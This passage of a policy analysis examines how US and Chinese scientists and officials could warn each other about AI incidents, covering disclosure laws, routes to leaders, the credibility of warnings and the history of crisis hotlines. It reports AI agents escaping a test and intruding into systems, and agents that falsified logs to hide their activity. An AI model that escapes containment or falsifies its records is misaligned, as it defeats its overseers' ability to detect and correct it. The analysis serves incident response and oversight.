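In Hugging Face's own, narrower account, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved large amounts of real attack code. Fortune (2026) later identified these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With AI analysis, it reconstructed the timeline and listed the stolen credentials in hours, which it said would usually take days. The company does not credit the model with stopping the attack.

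OpenAI came closer to Xiao's version when it wrote that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models" before the two companies were in touch. A list of stolen credentials helps defenders decide which ones to cancel, so the Chinese model may well have contributed to containment indirectly. Sherman (2026) also treats the episode as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

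A Chinese model contributed to the response to an American emergency, but this required no contact between Chinese and American people. Hugging Face said that none of the attacker's data left its systems. Z.ai's engineers could have learned about their model's part in the response from the public blog post.

### What an engineer may lawfully say

An American engineer who discovers that her company's AI agent is inside a Chinese hospital's computer systems would take a serious legal risk by telling a friend in Beijing. Her contract almost certainly forbids her to tell outsiders what she learns at work, and the company could dismiss or sue her. If the details are a trade secret, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to steal them or pass them on without permission, knowing that a foreign government will benefit. The Defend Trade Secrets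 Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially report a suspected breach of the law to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but it doesn't protect them if they tell a foreign official or scientist. Her safest lawful route therefore starts with someone in the United States.

The company has more freedom because it can waive its own confidentiality. OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency and could write to a Chinese hospital the same way if it stayed within American export rules.

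Under those rules, the Export Administration Regulations, giving a foreigner a technical explanation over the telephone can count as an export. Americans need a licence to give people in China certain non-public technical information, including know-how about advanced chips and some hacking software. The engineer would probably not need one to say that an agent had escaped, when it escaped and which internet addresses it was using. The controls on hacking technology also exempt "cyber incident response", which covers giving necessary information to the people responsible for dealing with an incident. She could therefore explain the break-in to the hospital's defenders, but she might still need a licence to send them a copy of the attack software.

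The restrictions are tighter for organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In 2025 the department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of AI, both of which had staff among the IDAIS signatories. Americans generally need a licence to send a listed organisation any technical information the regulations cover, even if it is harmless. The regulations do not cover published information, so a company might find it legally simpler to post a technical warning on its website than to send the same text privately to Z.ai, but criminals could then read it too.

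The Logan Act is less of an obstacle than its reputation suggests. It forbids unauthorized American citizens to communicate with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Prosecutors have brought charges under it only twice, both times in the nineteenth century, and have never won a conviction. Telling a Chinese scientist what an AI agent has done is far from what the Act forbids. Urging a Chinese official not to retaliate comes closer, and a cautious lawyer would advise leaving that to the State Department.

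Chinese law gives a scientist less freedom to speak. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that affect national security. It also requires state institutions to protect "work secrets", information that is not formally classified but could do harm if it leaked. In the first hours after an accident, a researcher at a state laboratory might not know how the authorities would classify it. She could safely repeat what the government or her employer had already published, and say more if her superiors approved.

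China's data rules would limit what evidence could be sent abroad. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must pass a government security review before they send "important data" abroad, and nobody may give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. The Shanghai hospital could not lawfully send its server logs to the FBI without that approval, though a doctor there could probably tell an American colleague that the computers were down. Separate rules from 2021 forbid people to give details of an unpublished software flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If the agent had got in through such a flaw in an American product, a Chinese engineer could report it to the American manufacturer but not to a computer scientist at Berkeley.

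A cautious Chinese scientist would ask for permission before calling an American about an accident. That could take hours or days. But if the call came, some official in China would probably already know about it.

### Nine days from an inbox to a prime minister

The Australian case also shows how slowly a message can be passed up after it arrives. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and the responsible minister admitted that it attracted hoaxes. Someone read the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it came in.

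Security staff began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. That day they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and in the evening they took the portal offline. But they graded the incident "low" in impact, and the agency's head of information security planned to tell the minister's office about it at a regular meeting two days later. The prime minister's office heard about it on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. A call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco followed three days later.

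The slow pace was partly reasonable, because the agent had got in three months earlier and nobody had found evidence that it had seen patients' records. More worryingly, Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to learn of the email, because staff had treated it as an ordinary cybersecurity report. A ministerial adviser suggested telling the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". In a US–China incident, the specialists best able to recognise a runaway agent could also be among the last to hear.

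Direct contact between leaders did not help either. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it for weeks, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

### Routes to China's leaders

An American from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would probably start with CISS, its Chinese host. People there would at least recognise this kind of message. In May 2026 Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that a government could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, collects her views and those of several other Chinese experts. According to the article,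 these experts do not speak for the government but help shape the debate in China.

CISS sends reports to government departments after its meetings, and Fu Ying could call former colleagues at the foreign ministry. Neither route has an announced procedure for handling a message that arrives at night.

Two other institutes in the same article might serve as relays. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants China and the United States to establish crisis communication and early warning for AI, provided China does not have to accept rules written by Washington. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations has warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies. Western analysts generally link that institute to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A message sent through it might reach powerful people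 quickly, but few American engineers would want to make the call, because they might have to explain it to the FBI.

A scientist would be more likely to think of CnAISDA, the network that acts as China's AI safety institute. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to MIRI. Yao and Xue have signed IDAIS statements, and Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Zeng and Xue also joined a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. All three would understand a technical warning, and each has some standing with the government. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, and Xue has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance.

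However, CnAISDA does not regulate anyone. It could help officials understand what had happened, but it could not order a hospital to disconnect its network or a company to stop running a model. Yao's reputation might get his message read quickly, but another office would still have to act on it.

China's foreign ministry has the authority to contact Washington, but it is not obvious which of its departments should receive a warning. The department for North America and Oceania led the Geneva talks in 2024, but the Chinese co-chair of the AI dialogue with Britain was Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department and coordinates the ministry's AI work. A Chinese person relaying the warning would have a much better idea than an American of whom to call first.

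Elmgren and Koh suggest that the ministry share the Chinese end of the incident channel with the Cyberspace Administration of China, or let that agency lead. They note that the ministry lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration is China's main AI regulator and oversees security assessments of models before release, so its staff could pass a message to technical experts without first sending it up the political hierarchy.

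The Cyberspace Administration also has an unusually short path to China's top leaders. It is both a state regulator and a Communist Party body, and as a Party body it serves a commission that Xi chairs. Elmgren and Koh would prefer it to handle foreign warnings in its state role.

The Chinese government might hear about the intrusion at the Shanghai hospital before any American called. Under Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and other network operators within four. By the time OpenAI or Anthropic had confirmed that the agent was its own, Chinese officials might have been discussing the intrusion for days. An American message would then explain the intrusion rather than warn of it, and officials would weigh it against whatever explanation they had already settled on.

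Vice-Premier He Lifeng's team is closest to the incident channel, because his trade talks with Bessent now cover AI. He sits on the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking group, and can get a message to Xi. But a computer scientist is unlikely to be able to contact him directly. CISS or the foreign ministry could ask his office to act, which would add at least one more person to the chain.

The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 gives officials a reason to pass such a message upwards. It lists AI security incidents among the events for which governments at every level are supposed to prepare. A provincial official who hears of a runaway agent can therefore treat it as a recognised kind of emergency, with less fear of bothering superiors over a research problem.

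In July 2026, more than a year after the plan appeared, Xi was still urging countries to establish monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, so the listing does not mean that these systems exist. Elmgren and Koh describe AI incident reporting as underdeveloped in both China and the United States, but they would set up the channel anyway because waiting for mature reporting could take too long.

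### Routes to America's leaders

A Chinese scientist trying to warn Washington would have more people to call than an American scientist trying to warn Beijing, but those people change jobs more often. The Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue include Colin Kahl, who served under Biden, and Ryan Hass, who worked in Obama's White House. Both could probably have reached a senior official quickly while their party was in power. Under Trump, they would more likely call a career official, who would have to persuade a political appointee to listen.

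Every new president replaces thousands of appointees, which means many of an unofficial network's American members lose their access at once. Dialogues can limit this loss by recruiting people from both parties. Jack Shanahan, for example, ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center during Trump's first term. But an official who was easy to reach then may since have left government or fallen out with the president.

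The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be a better place to send technical news. It is the US government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers and has agreements to test the major laboratories' models before release. The administration's AI Action Plan also directs it to set standards for responding to AI incidents. If someone at CnAISDA sent CAISI the addresses from which an unknown agent was attacking a hospital, its staff could ask each American laboratory whether the agent was theirs, which a retired ambassador could not easily do.

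CAISI has no authority to reassure Beijing or negotiate with it. Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department lead the American end of the channel and that CAISI supply the technical knowledge. Under their plan, a diplomat would receive a warning and an engineer would check it. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with other governments, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is due to deal with AI models that can hack.

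In practice, the Treasury has taken the lead. Bessent manages relations with China and negotiates with He, so a message that reached his staff could go straight to China's negotiator. But his staff work mainly on finance and trade, and would probably need CAISI or a company to tell them whether a report of a runaway agent made sense.

Whichever office received the message would also be involved in the dispute over chips. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new chip restrictions that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says that the State Department also helped draft them. These offices disagree with one another. That month Bessent publicly pointed to the Commerce Department's failure to put a particular company on a trade blacklist. If a relay picked one office,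 another might distrust the message because of where it had come from.

A warning has to reach the White House for the president to decide what to do. Former officials may still know someone on the National Security Council staff, but a company's executives may have a faster route. The chief executive of a leading laboratory can usually get a call returned in Washington, and the laboratory's engineers can check the warning before the call. A Chinese scientist who suspected an American model might therefore do best to write first to the laboratory's security team, with enough detail for the team to search its records. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the puzzle the same day they finally compared what they knew.

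### Travel, suspicion and working phone numbers

All these routes depend on people who know each other, and both governments have made it harder for people to form those relationships. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People could still go, but they had to report their plans in advance and brief officials when they returned.

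Xiao recommends virtual platforms as well as meetings in third countries. Video calls cost little and would keep contact details up to date, though they do not replace the dinners that Chris Meserole valued.

Americans have reasons for caution too. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Several of those cases collapsed, but scientists had seen colleagues criminally charged. Some former officials also keep security clearances, and clearance holders must report close and continuing contacts with foreigners.

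A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia has added to the suspicion. In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. That suspicion is an allegation, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company or national secrets. Huang later acknowledged a relationship and resigned. The affair had nothing to do with scientific dialogue, but American researchers who read about it may hesitate to answer an unexpected call from China.

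Participants could reduce this risk by telling their employers and governments about their contacts before an emergency arises. An American whose security office already knows that she speaks to someone at Tsinghua every month would have less to explain if that person called her with a warning.

They would also have to agree on how to communicate. Many American researchers would choose the encrypted messaging app Signal, but it has not worked normally in mainland China since 2021. Many Chinese contacts use WeChat, whose messages the Chinese authorities can obtain. That might not bother an American sending a warning to Beijing, since she wants to reach Chinese officials, but it would matter a great deal to a Chinese scientist reporting an accident at his own laboratory.

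## Whether the other side would believe the warning

A warning can reach the right office in time and still fail, because the official who reads it may think it is a lie. The experts who met in Thailand in 2024 had already encountered this problem in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. In the scenario, one country's weapon hits an aircraft and kills a pilot from another country. The first country then has to convince the second that nobody intended the killing and that an algorithm went wrong.

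### The Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise

The organisers called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, so no player had to defend Washington or Beijing. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the players very quickly concluded that neither country would believe such a claim from the other, and called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

This is thin evidence. It comes from one anonymous person who was closely involved in the dialogue and was explaining why it was useful. The Americans used such scenarios partly to show that principles were not enough, so the players' conclusion is hardly surprising. The published account omits how many people played, what evidence the accused country could offer, and whether anyone tried the scenario again with better evidence.

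Public anger over a dead pilot could make real leaders harder to persuade than a room of experts. But they might accept a doubtful explanation if they badly wanted to avoid a war.

The official thought a country could prove an accident only if its people had done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand. The exercise is therefore evidence about a denial made without that work.

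### Why a denial carries little information

Suppose Green-Land's weapon killed Blue-Land's pilot. Green-Land will say it was an accident if it was one, and will probably say the same if it was an attack, because lying has no downside and might prevent retaliation. Blue-Land therefore learns almost nothing from the statement.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how little the message should change Blue-Land's beliefs. Suppose Blue-Land's leaders start with a 20% belief in an accident and an 80% belief in an attack, so the odds of an accident are 1 to 4, or 0.25. They multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving this message after an accident divided by the chance of receiving it after an attack.

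If Green-Land would deny intent after 95% of accidents and 90% of attacks, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The new odds are about 0.26, so the denial raises Blue-Land's belief that the event was an accident by one percentage point, to 21%.

Suppose Green-Land also sends the weapon's logs within a day. To fake them, it would have to invent sensor readings, software versions and commands that agreed with one another and with whatever Blue-Land's radar had recorded. If Green-Land could produce convincing logs after 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, such logs would be 12 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. Receiving them would raise Blue-Land's odds of an accident to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

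All the numbers in the table are invented, and every row starts from the same 20% belief.

| What Blue-Land receives | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Belief in an accident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| A denial with convincing logs | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| The same, if logs are easier to fake | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A denial, but no convincing logs after Blue-Land asks for them | 40% | 95% | 10% |

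The last row shows that secrecy can hurt an innocent government. Green-Land might withhold the logs because they would reveal how good its sensors are. But once Blue-Land expects to see them, it will hold their absence against Green-Land, leaving Green-Land worse off than before it spoke.

Logs can also mislead even when the government sending them is honest. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A laboratory could pass on such logs without knowing they were false. The victim's records are a useful check because neither the agent's developer nor its government controls them. However, an agent inside the victim's network might alter those too.

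Some actions are as informative as logs. For example, Green-Land could ground every weapon of the same type. After a real accident it would give up little, since it needs to find the fault anyway, but a government planning further attacks would lose weapons it was about to use. Grounding them would not expose an attacker that wanted to strike only once, but it would make a second strike less likely.

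Blue-Land's leaders may have to decide before the logs arrive. A commentary on China-US Focus warns that fighting at the speed of AI could turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation that is hard to contain.

### An accident is always possible, and hard to plead

Blue-Land would be wrong to rule out an accident. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* argues that even after rigorous review, operators acting in good faith can cause civilian harm that nobody could have foreseen. In the Tsinghua center's 2026 collection (Xiao and colleagues), Xiao writes that more autonomous and opaque systems may make it harder for governments to distinguish malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack.

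Promises of human control, such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, could make it even harder for a government to plead that a shot was an accident. If Green-Land had made such a promise, Blue-Land could reason that a person must have approved the shot. Green-Land could answer only by admitting that it had broken its promise or lost control of its weapon, and an innocent government might delay that admission for days.

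In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl proposes a stricter rule for encounters like this one, requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons when the two countries' forces meet in peacetime, for example when one side's jets intercept the other's aircraft. That would probably make accidents rarer, but any that still happened would look more suspicious. Sun Chenghao, who replied in the same collection, wants countries to be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person in charge merely gives formal approval. A reliable record of who approved what would help Green-Land more than the promise of human control.

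In a cyber incident, a government would also weigh its own investigators' findings. Researchers disagree about how much those investigators will be able to find. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expects it to become impossible to say with confidence who carried out an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) is less certain, though it accepts that attackers using similar AI tools will be harder to tell apart and that framing somebody else may become easier. Investigators would still have other clues, such as the attacker's servers, its likely motives and intercepted communications, which AI could help them interpret.

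The second view is more convincing, because much of that evidence does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. Even so, in the Shanghai hospital example, Chinese investigators might trace the agent to an American laboratory and still not know whether somebody had sent it to attack the hospital.

### What a trusted caller adds

Now suppose an American scientist calls a Tsinghua colleague about the hospital. The two have known each other for seven years through one of the dialogues. The American says the agent escaped during a test and that she has spoken to the engineers who ran the test.

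A dialogue participant's call to a colleague on the other side is more credible than a spokesman's statement because lying would damage her reputation. If her colleague finds out she lied, he will probably never trust her again, and he will tell others. A spokesman who repeats a false denial will keep his job, because delivering official statements is part of it.

She can also answer questions. Her colleague might ask why the agent kept trying the same password, or what it had been told to look for, and he knows enough to judge the replies. A liar would have to invent technical details on the spot and keep them consistent.

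Finally, he can compare the call with what she has said before. People learn most about a colleague's honesty when she admits things that reflect badly on her own side. Edelman, the former US official in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that he found it significant to hear from Beijing that technology was moving faster than even its own government could keep up with. Someone who has been frank about such weaknesses is easier to believe when she says her country meant no harm.

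The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much her word should count. She might vouch for the accident after 50% of real accidents, and after 20% of attacks because somebody had misled or pressured her. The ratio would then be 2.5, and a starting belief of 20% that the event was an accident would rise to about 38%. That is well above what the bare denial achieves, but an attack would still be the more likely explanation.

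Her word and the logs together would raise the belief to 88% if they were independent, but they probably would not be. If she formed her opinion by reading the same logs, a forgery good enough to fool her could also fool Beijing, and her call would add little to the logs.

### What the caller cannot vouch for

The scientist may know what the agent did inside the laboratory's test, but she almost certainly does not know whether an American intelligence agency had access to the agent or was running a separate operation against the same hospital. Even if she honestly reports that the engineers made a mistake, she cannot rule out that someone in her government exploited it.

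The American participant also cannot prove that her government is not using her. If Washington wanted to deceive Beijing, it would do well to tell a false story to someone honest and let her repeat it, because her Chinese colleague would see that she was sincere. Her reputation is evidence that she believes what she says, but Beijing also needs to know whether it is true.

An American who received a call from China might reasonably treat it as a message that some Chinese official had approved, since a cautious Chinese scientist would ask for permission first. That would give the call more authority but make it less useful as an independent opinion. Officials in Beijing might assume that calls from Americans also have official approval, and could then mistake one worried engineer's guess for the position of the US government.

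Deniability makes the problem worse. In a crisis, Beijing would want a statement that Washington could not later disown. A bare official denial is unconvincing because a guilty government risks so little by making one. It risks even less by sending the denial through a professor, because Washington can say she was speaking for herself if the denial is exposed as false.

Washington could confirm the professor's account to Beijing, but the official confirmation would then be the message that mattered, and her call would have been an introduction to it. The call could still be useful if it persuaded someone in Shanghai to save the server's logs an hour earlier.

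### When official and unofficial messages disagree

The professor's call could also do harm if it contradicted an official message. Suppose she tells her colleague that the agent belongs to an American laboratory and is still running. An hour later, the State Department tells the Chinese foreign ministry that it has no evidence of American involvement. Both statements might be honest, because the laboratory may not have told the department yet. But Chinese officials could see the contradiction as a cover-up that the professor had accidentally exposed, or as a deliberate attempt to confuse them.

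If an incident involved a weapon, a third account of it might arrive through the two militaries' own contacts. Nobody outside the two governments knows how they would reconcile an alert on the incident channel, a message from the military and a professor's telephone call.

A caller can reduce the risk of being contradicted by officials if she reports only what she saw and when. A report that "the agent was still sending requests at 3 p.m." can remain credible even if an official statement gives a different account of who was responsible. If she adds that the US government was not involved, she is making a claim she cannot support and officials may later contradict.

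The person on the line might also be an impostor. Kahl's proposed checks against synthetic messages cover only official political and military channels, so they would not apply to a private call between two professors. Yet a convincing fake of a well-known scientist could cause a lot of trouble. The professors would have to agree on their own check, such as a question only the two of them could answer.

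### Intelligence collection at the meetings

Participants in these dialogues expect someone in the room to be collecting information on them. The former official at the Thailand meeting did not mind, because the Americans wanted their views reported. Jack Shanahan said he understood the pessimism about such talks and went into every meeting aware of the risks.

Americans collect information too. The former US officials Chow quotes value official AI talks partly for what Washington can learn from them, and a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue would be wise to assume Washington has the same interest in that dialogue.

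The former official's answer works for opinions that participants want both governments to hear. It is less reassuring in an emergency, when a caller also needs to ask questions. An American who asks what the intruder reached in the hospital's network may be trying to help, but she would ask the same question if she were finding out for an American agency how well its attack had worked. Her colleague could not easily tell which she was doing, and a security officer listening to the call would probably assume she was working for the agency. She would do better to start with what she knows, such as the AI agent's internet addresses, and let the hospital decide what to tell her.

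Intelligence reporting could help or hurt the credibility of an American participant who calls with a warning. Chinese intelligence officers who have followed the dialogue for years may have notes on which Americans told the truth, and those notes could support her. But an officer who reports her call might leave out her doubts or describe the warning as something Washington had planted. The official who reads the report would have no way to ask her what she meant.

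### Definitions that separate accidents from attacks

The participants have discussed several ways to make a warning more believable, but most remain proposals. Shared definitions are the furthest along, because the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have already produced parallel glossaries.

The definitions the two countries would need in a crisis are still only proposals. Kahl wants them to define intentional disruption or destruction of a system and distinguish it from accidental or unauthorised disruption or destruction. He also wants them to draw up a joint list of the ways military AI can fail. At present, a government that says "accident" might mean a software error, a sensor confused by the weather, or an officer who acted without orders. Blue-Land might forgive a software error but demand that Green-Land arrest an officer who acted without orders.

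The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that an official body work on definitions, routinely exchange information on AI risks, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The incident channel would supply part of the notification. Neither government has announced a joint review.

### Investigations that the other side could trust

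The Thailand group also worked on how a country should investigate an accident with its own weapon. The former official had in mind anything from a single death to the loss of a tank or a ship. The full text of the group's white paper, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, spells out what CNAS summarised in a sentence. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It suggests that standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" could cover four matters:

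1. which incidents are serious enough to investigate, and whether the investigation should stay within the country concerned
2. how investigators would work, including their access to secret information about the system and what they could publish
3. how the owner would repair the fault and limit the damage
4. how much the owner would tell others about the incident, the investigation and the repair

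The experts left the first matter open, which is important because Blue-Land has little reason to trust an inquiry that Green-Land runs alone. Common rules would at least let Blue-Land check whether Green-Land had followed the agreed steps, even if it could not inspect the weapon.

The findings would come too late for the first decisions, but a commitment made in advance could still help on the first day. If Green-Land had accepted the rules and was guilty, it would have to either start a procedure that might expose it or publicly refuse. If it was innocent, it would have less to fear, so its offer to start at once would give Blue-Land better evidence than a denial alone.

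An honest investigation might also fail to find the cause. Sisson's list of technical failures includes AI model errors that nobody can identify. To a suspicious government, "we do not know why it fired" would sound like a cover-up. The error logs Sun proposes could help. Militaries would record every case in which a system's decision differed sharply from what its operators expected, such as a drone picking the wrong target. If Green-Land had recorded five similar mistakes before the pilot's death, its claim of a sixth would be easier to believe, provided it could show that it had not written the records afterwards.

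All of this is still expert advice, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced adopting such standards. Both have also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Even if adopted, the proposed standards would not cover the Shanghai hospital, because they concern military systems and the agent came from a private laboratory.

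### Evidence that can be checked without exposing secrets

The best evidence of an accident is often information that the state that holds it wants to hide. Kahl notes that the openness needed to build confidence can reveal weaknesses and help spies. He suggests exchanging testing principles and descriptions of how each country tests its military AI, but not the code. The white paper similarly suggests that states consider publishing the criteria they use to judge how severe an AI accident could be. Such documents would let the other side check whether an explanation given after an incident fitted the rules published before it, though they would not prove that a particular killing was an accident.

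Cryptographic hashes already solve part of the technical problem. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Every hour, a laboratory could send an outside organisation the hash of its agents' logs without sending the logs themselves. After an incident, it could release the logs for the relevant hour, and anybody could check them against the earlier hash to confirm that the laboratory had not rewritten them. This method cannot show that the logs were true when the computer saved them, so the laboratory would have to prevent the agents from accessing the recording system.

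Some evidence would remain too sensitive to release. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a way to hold states accountable for such weapons. It would protect intelligence sources through sealed submissions, as international criminal courts do when judges examine evidence in private. It also argues that any standard for blaming a state should exclude claims based on classified evidence which that state cannot test, though it leaves others to draft the rule. These two ideas conflict, because the accused state may be unable to test sealed evidence. Sealed evidence also needs a judge whom both sides trust. Neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court, and they have not agreed on anyone else to review the evidence.

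## What earlier US–China crises show

In early October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington had no diplomatic relations with Beijing and received the warning through India. American officials thought Panikkar was too friendly to the Chinese Communists, and many thought the warning was a bluff. American troops crossed the parallel, and within weeks they were fighting the Chinese army.

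Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, point out that Washington never asked Beijing whether it should take the warning seriously. The warning was true, came from the top of the Chinese government and arrived in time, but the Americans distrusted the intermediary and had no direct line to Beijing to check it. The two governments have since set up several lines, but Beijing has often not answered them.

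### The record of the hotlines

The two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had chosen the wrong building because of outdated maps, an explanation Beijing never accepted. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who would not speak to him for several days and suspended military contacts.

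On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Freeman and McFarland say the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Pacific Forum (2022) says the silence lasted 24 hours and quotes an embassy official who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". Elmgren and Koh say calls on the line between the two presidents went unanswered, while Pacific Forum says nobody used it.

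The Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008, and the two sides added video in 2015. The table covers the crises before and after it.

| Year | Crisis | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Clinton telephones Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision near Hainan | The ambassador telephones the foreign ministry | An answer after 12 hours, or 24 in another account |
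| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The Pentagon telephones the Chinese military | Nobody picks up; the two sides talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The Americans ask for it back by radio | The Chinese crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them; apparently nobody uses the Defense Telephone Link |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack | General Mark Milley telephones General Li Zuocheng | Li takes the call |
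| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The defense secretary and Milley try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defense secretary asks for a call | China's defence minister declines |

Most of this record comes from American officials and analysts, who have more reason to publicise a refused call than a routine one. Pacific Forum notes that the two militaries regularly use the Defense Telephone Link for ordinary business.

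Beijing usually resumes negotiations about communication after a crisis has passed. For example, China suspended its crisis channels during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, and talks on the presidential link began afterward, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). China's agreement to set up the incident channel is therefore weak evidence that it would answer a call during a crisis.

The Defense Telephone Link is slow partly by design. One capital requests a call, the other agrees, and they fix a time before the officials talk. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), presents the 48-hour notice requirement as less strict than Elmgren and Koh do. According to the report, the agreement gives the other side at least 48 hours to respond but does not stop top officials from talking immediately.

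### Why Beijing did not answer

The hotline equipment generally works. David Sedney, a former Pentagon official who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans who called with holiday greetings. On more sensitive subjects, he said, they would say they had to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen."

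China refused the call in 2023 for political reasons. Its Defence Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". In 2022 China left the telephone link formally open but cancelled several other military talks, and Elmgren and Koh think these cancellations made the link effectively unusable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes a Chinese scholar, Wang Xue, who writes that China refuses and delays calls in order to show resolve and exert pressure.

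Chinese officials may also stay silent because they are waiting for instructions. Freeman and McFarland explain that no official wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A junior official who spoke sooner could face accusations of foreign influence. Even Dong Jun, the defence minister when the Jamestown article was published, had no seat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. An American caller cannot tell whether an unanswered call means that Beijing is refusing to talk or that its leaders are still deciding. Better procedures could shorten the wait for instructions but would do little about a deliberate refusal.

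Chinese strategists also object to the purpose of hotlines, fearing that a reliable line would make American patrols near China's coast less risky and therefore more frequent. This objection is weaker for AI accidents, because an American laboratory gains nothing if its agents escape into a Chinese hospital. A related suspicion, reported by the Associated Press, applies more directly. Chinese leaders see hotlines as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. An American official explaining that the hospital intrusion was a mistake would sound much like Clinton in 1999, when he said the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade was a mistake.

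The Jamestown article concludes that Beijing answers when it fears escalation and otherwise stays silent. That fits 2020, when Beijing feared an attack, and perhaps 2023. It fits Pelosi's visit poorly, because China held large military exercises around Taiwan while American officials felt they were "watching two trains on a collision path". The theory is also hard to test, because whether Beijing answers is one of the few signs outsiders have of how worried it is.

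The Chinese military can sometimes answer quickly. At least six hotlines connect Chinese and Indian commanders along their disputed border, and they work without the 48-hour procedure. The officers on those lines are local, know the area and deal with a narrow range of problems. A line between technical offices for AI incidents could have similar advantages if both governments let their staff speak.

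### Calls between scientists in January 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is the closest test so far of what scientists can do for each other in an emergency. Specialists who had known one another for years faced a sudden danger they did not understand, while officials in one country had reasons to hide it.

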